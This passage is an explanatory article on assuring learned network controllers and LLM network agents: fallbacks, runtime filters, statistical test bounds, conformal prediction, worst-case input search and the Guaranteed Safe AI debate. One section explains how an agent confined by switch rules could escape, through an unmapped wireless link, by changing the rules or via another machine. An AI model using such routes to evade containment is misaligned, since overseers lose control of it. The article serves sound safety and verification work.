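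A sender without a model of its link can still switch to a simpler controller when conditions look unfamiliar, but nobody has proved that switching keeps the sender safe.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Pensieve. Their backup was a simple rule that picks the bitrate from the amount of buffered video. They compared three signals for switching:

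- recent download speeds that don't resemble the training data
- disagreement among five policies trained from different starting weights
- disagreement among five neural networks that predict Pensieve's future reward

The evaluation used two sets of real mobile measurements and four synthetic ones. When Pensieve ran on the kind of data it had trained on, it always beat the buffer rule. The versions with a fallback scored between the two, so the protection reduced quality somewhat in familiar conditions. On the 30 combinations in which training and test data differed, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random.

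All three signals improved the average, median and worst results on those mismatched combinations. Unfamiliar download speeds were the safest signal, with the best average and the best worst case. Disagreement among policies worked poorly, with an average still below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that good policies can differ even on familiar data, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. The safest signal also needed the least training time, less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra policy.

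Switching completely away from a learned policy gives up its strengths along with its weaknesses. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents ReGuard, a tool that makes smaller corrections. It searches for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than conventional ones, then derives rules that make the controller act less or more aggressively in similar situations. In the conditions ReGuard found, one of the controllers tested, a load balancer called Park, sent 76 per cent of jobs to a single slow server, although at least one fast server was idle 98 per cent of the time.

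The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 per cent of the performance gap for the three controllers tested, and results in normal conditions improved slightly. For Sage, a congestion controller, repeated searches and corrections reduced the average gap from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent. The rules raised the time for each decision from about 4.1 milliseconds to at most 5, within the 10 milliseconds available.

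Hè and colleagues prove that the controller's worst gap is at least as large as the gap in any bad case ReGuard finds. Their theorem sets no upper limit on the gap that remains after the correction, so an operator can't treat the protected controller as verified.

### When no action is safe

A filter can only choose among the available actions. *SafeSABR* (2026) describes a filter for video over Starlink's satellite links, where capacity can drop abruptly. The filter predicts a capacity that the link should sustain and lowers any requested bitrate that could drain the playback buffer. If no bitrate passes this test, it picks the lowest, which could still drain the buffer.

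Even the lowest bitrate may be too high for the link. At 300 kilobits per second, a four-second chunk contains 1,200 kilobits. If the link slows to 100 kilobits per second, the download takes 12 seconds, and a player with 8 seconds of video in its buffer stalls for 4. No filter can prevent this once the link has slowed. A shield could have kept a larger buffer beforehand, but only if its model allowed for such a slow link. The alternative is to weaken the requirement, for example by limiting how long a stall may last.

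*SafeLink-Agent* (2026) tested similar filters on three learned bitrate controllers. The version that adapts to warning signs such as a low buffer usually had the lowest risk of severe stalls, but they still affected 8 to 11 per cent of sessions under difficult conditions. This version also intervened more often than a fixed filter and could result in lower viewing quality. On Pensieve, filtering improved quality as well as safety, because avoiding long stalls raised quality more than the lower bitrate reduced it.

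### The rules around the agent

Engineers may be unable to verify an agent that runs on a company's servers, but its packets pass through switches with explicit forwarding rules. Suppose the agent's machine has one connection, and the switch at the other end drops everything addressed to the payroll server. A reachability check can prove that no packet from that machine reaches the payroll server, whatever the agent sends.

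The proof applies only if the verifier's model matches the deployed network. It fails if the machine has a wireless connection that is missing from the map, or if the agent can change the switch's rules. The agent might also get the data through another machine that is allowed to contact the payroll server. Engineers therefore also have to check indirect routes, and a forwarding table doesn't show which requests the other machine will accept.

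## What can be said about learned controllers too large to verify?

diffRL's solvers ran out of time on some queries about a Pensieve network with about 103,000 parameters. The language models that engineers now propose for running networks have billions. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, studied a traffic controller built on a model with 8 billion parameters, nearly 80,000 times as many. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model of a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Many operators couldn't try anyway, because they rent the model through an interface that returns its answers but not its weights. They can only test it from outside.

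### Language models that operate networks

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools it can call. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent diagnoses a fault. After someone reports that a customer's traffic has slowed down, the model chooses a measurement, such as detailed telemetry from one switch. A program carries out the measurement, and the model uses the result to choose the next step.

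Cloud companies already use such agents. Alibaba Cloud's agent, BiAn, correctly identified the faulty device in 95.5 per cent of 357 incidents. Agents have done less well on public benchmarks. Wang and colleagues recreated 640 incidents in emulated networks and tested three models, including GPT-5. The larger models were better at noticing that something was wrong, but they still struggled to find the faulty device and the cause. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 13 to 38 per cent on large, realistic tasks, with some as low as 3 per cent. Newer models may well do better.

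BiAn's figure also doesn't account for false alarms. According to *FaulT-Bench* (2026), Alibaba, Meta and ByteDance tested their agents only on incidents with a real fault and an accurate report, so those tests didn't measure how often the agents blame a device in a healthy network. If 50 of 1,000 alerts are real faults, an agent that finds 48 of them but wrongly reports a fault in 10 per cent of the other alerts will produce 95 false reports alongside the 48 correct ones.

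### How much a clean test record proves

If a controller fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p = 3/n. An operator who sees no failures in n trials can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

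If a controller completes 100 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Wang and colleagues cite reports that engineers at large providers resolve more than 200 incidents a week by hand. At 200 a week, collecting three million incidents to use as trials would take nearly 290 years. An emulator running one trial a minute would need 5.7 years, but a thousand copies running in parallel could finish in about two days.

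Observed failures raise the bound. If BiAn's 357 incidents were a random sample of Alibaba's incidents, its 16 mistakes would put an upper bound of about 6.7 per cent on its error rate.

The method does not depend on the number of parameters, so it works equally well for Aurora's 48 neurons and for a language model. But it does depend on how the operator chooses the trials. Wang and colleagues created their 640 incidents by combining 54 kinds of fault with different networks. An agent that passed all 640 would seem to have a failure rate below 0.5 per cent. If its success depended only on the kind of fault, however, the test would amount to 54 independent trials, and the bound would be about 5 per cent. Either figure would apply to the benchmark's mix of faults, which may differ from an operator's.

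A controller can also have a low failure rate even if it fails every time in some rare condition, but that rate will rise if an attacker learns to create the condition. Choosing the best of several candidates weakens the bound. If an operator tests 20 policies and keeps one that never failed, the bound roughly doubles to 6/n, because each extra policy is another chance for a bad one to pass every test by chance.

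Small test sets also make it hard to compare agents. If an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 61 to 79 per cent, so an agent that solves 75 may be no better. Zhou and colleagues generate new tasks automatically, so they can run enough tests to tell agents apart. With the extra tests, the overlap between the agents' confidence intervals fell from 85 per cent to zero.

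### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around each of a model's predictions, again without looking inside the model. Suppose a neural network predicts the delay that will follow each change in sending rate. An engineer runs it on 99 cases that were not in its training data and records how far off each prediction was. If the 95th smallest error is 12 milliseconds, the engineer allows 12 milliseconds on either side of each new prediction. The true delay will then fall within that range with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

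The calculation assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. For n old cases and a permitted miss rate α, the engineer uses the old error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the engineer uses the largest of the n errors as the margin, the chance of a miss is at most 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a chance of one in a million takes about a million cases. This is fewer than the three million clean trials above because the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over all the sets of cases that the engineer might have collected. To be 95 per cent confident that the margin actually chosen has a miss rate below one in a million, the engineer again needs about three million cases.

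The probability is also an average over situations. A range that is right every time in nine tenths of cases but only half the time in the busiest tenth is still right 95 per cent of the time overall.

The guarantee can fail if the traffic changes. Suppose the errors are spread evenly from 0 to 20 milliseconds, so a margin of 19 milliseconds covers 95 per cent of them. If a new route doubles every error, the same margin covers only 47.5 per cent.

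The controller's own actions cause the same problem even if other traffic stays the same. A sender that speeds up whenever the predicted range looks safe will fill queues more than the sender that produced the original 99 cases, and the predictions may be worse for full queues. Successive measurements on one connection aren't exchangeable either, since a full queue is usually still full a moment later. An engineer can treat each complete run as one case and record its largest error, but this takes 99 runs instead of 99 decisions, and the engineer has to collect them with the final controller.

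Adaptive versions widen the margin after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target even if the traffic changes. However, many of those misses may come just after a change, when the operator most needs the prediction.

### Searching for the worst input

A good average can hide inputs on which a controller fails badly. Researchers have searched for such inputs in traffic engineering, the task of splitting traffic among a network's paths, where software can also compute the best possible answer. The search looks for the traffic matrix I, a table of the demand between each pair of sites, that maximizes

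OPT(I) − C(I),

where OPT(I) is the most traffic that any method could route and C(I) is the amount the controller routes.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, which turns this question into a problem for an optimization solver. MetaOpt analyzes heuristics, which are fast hand-written methods that may miss the best answer. One of them, demand pinning, sends every small demand along its shortest path and optimizes routes only for the large ones.

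Suppose one-way links run from A to B and from B to C, and a longer route runs from A to C without passing through B. Each link can carry 10 units. The demands are 10 units from A to B, 10 from B to C, and 4 from A to C. If demand pinning treats any demand below 5 as small, it sends the 4 units through B, which leaves room for only 6 units of each large demand, or 16 units delivered in total. Sending the 4 units by the longer route would deliver all 24. The gap is twice the pinned demand, so it is largest when that demand is just below the threshold.

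Such patterns can help researchers find a repair. Namyar and colleagues changed one heuristic based on the inputs MetaOpt found, and its worst gap shrank by a factor of 12.5.

MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of the method it analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues explain that it can't analyse Teal, which combines a neural network with an iterative repair procedure. A rented language model comes with no mathematical description either. Their tool, LENS, only has to run the controller. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that edits the traffic matrix and receives the resulting performance gap as its reward.

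LENS then works out which demands affect the gap most by replacing one demand at a time with other permitted values and measuring the average gap. If the gap falls from 40 to an average of 25, that demand scores 15. LENS freezes the demands with high scores and continues to adjust those with low scores. Without this refinement, the gaps LENS found were often several times smaller.

The researchers tested Teal and LMTE, the controller with the 8-billion-parameter language model, on the layout of Google's network between data centres. They trained each controller until its accuracy on ordinary test cases exceeded 99.5 per cent.

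| Controller | Largest gap found, any demands | Largest gap found, with limits on demands |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

The percentages are shares of the network's total link capacity. Every unit of traffic uses at least one link, so even the best method can't route more than that capacity. The losses are therefore at least as large as the table shows when measured as a share of the traffic the best method would have delivered. For LMTE, the limits kept each demand, and the total, within the largest values in the training data. The 15.4 per cent loss is therefore not the result of an unrealistically heavy load, although that combination of demands might never occur.

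LENS also tested a language model that assigns graphics processors to jobs. On the ordinary test set, the model's worst result was 4 units of throughput below the best possible. LENS found cases where the model fell more than 100 units short, even though the search had to stay close to the training data.

All these gaps are lower bounds on the worst case. With limits on demands, LENS found a gap of 15.4 per cent for LMTE, about 180 per cent larger than the best result from older black-box methods, such as making small random changes and keeping the improvements. An operator using only those methods would have estimated the worst case at about 5.5 per cent. A better search than LENS might likewise find a larger gap.

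Only an exhaustive search can set an upper limit on how badly a controller can perform, either by trying every input or by proving that the remaining ones can't be worse. A network with 12 sites has 132 demands, and if each can take only ten values, there are 10¹³² traffic matrices. MetaOpt's solver can rule out large groups of them because it uses equations that describe the heuristic. LENS eventually matched MetaOpt's proven worst case for demand pinning, which shows that LENS can find the true maximum. But nobody has a proven maximum for LMTE to compare LENS's result with.

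An operator could still give LMTE a proven limit by running demand pinning alongside it. A program would calculate how much traffic each method would deliver and install the better answer. The result could never be worse than demand pinning, so MetaOpt's proven limit for demand pinning would also apply to it. Like a runtime filter, this works however large the neural network is. It takes extra computing time, and the limit may not hold if the real traffic differs from the demands used in the calculation.

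### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems far more capable than a traffic controller should come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. A closed-loop proof about Aurora has the same parts, though its environment model covers only a network link.

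The proposal's guarantees concern the formal world model, so nobody has to analyse billions of weights. Nora Ammann explains this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights are intractable. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. The AI system has to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks the action if the proof is wrong. Checking a proof is simple and takes little compute, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Batfish can play a similar role for router configurations written by a language model, except that it analyses the configurations itself rather than checking a submitted proof.

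The physicist Max Tegmark described another way to handle networks too large to verify in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it in Python, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. He called this a toy example. As with an extracted decision tree, the proof is useful only if the code replaces the network.

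In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software lacked certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

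Modelling living things is even harder. Dickson discusses a proposal for DNA-making machines that provably can't produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good model, someone would still have to measure the body's initial state. He also argues that safety proofs for drones or DNA machines would be worth a lot of money, so if they were practical, some should already exist.

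Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. Similarly, the queue model used earlier lets other people's traffic take any value within a range. To rule out infection by a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which is much easier than simulating a body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro makes a narrower proposal for a machine that can make only DNA sequences approved by a safety board.

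Both answers make the proof easier by forbidding many harmless things, and the main disagreement is over how much they would forbid. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and useful, and he calls the programme "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects to test the idea were already under way.

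Dickson also says the proponents promise zero failures. Agustin Martinez Suñe disagrees, because the specification can set a maximum probability of harm. That goal is more modest, but estimating the probability still requires a world model that people can trust.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its safety really were guaranteed. This objection is less convincing, because a monitor can detect when the assumptions behind a guarantee fail. The packet-queue filter of Bilal and colleagues does this when too much traffic arrives.

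Specifying safety may be harder than modelling the environment. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that an engineer can prove that a program behaves as intended, but not that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. That would require describing every way other systems can fail. In reply to a related question, Omohundro says he wants to prove that important infrastructure can withstand attacks by AI systems, instead of proving that an AI system is harmless. Ammann also limits the scope, and considers the approach promising for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

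The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to pay for specialised AI systems that could write models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says he dropped this part because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went instead to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks countries are now less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers.

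Dickson had accepted that AI would help find proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain the obstacles. The revised programme starts with cybersecurity, where both are easier, and lists telecommunications networks among many possible later applications. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the Internet. Engineers can specify exactly which packets a firewall should let through, so even a complete success would not answer Dickson's doubts about the physical world.
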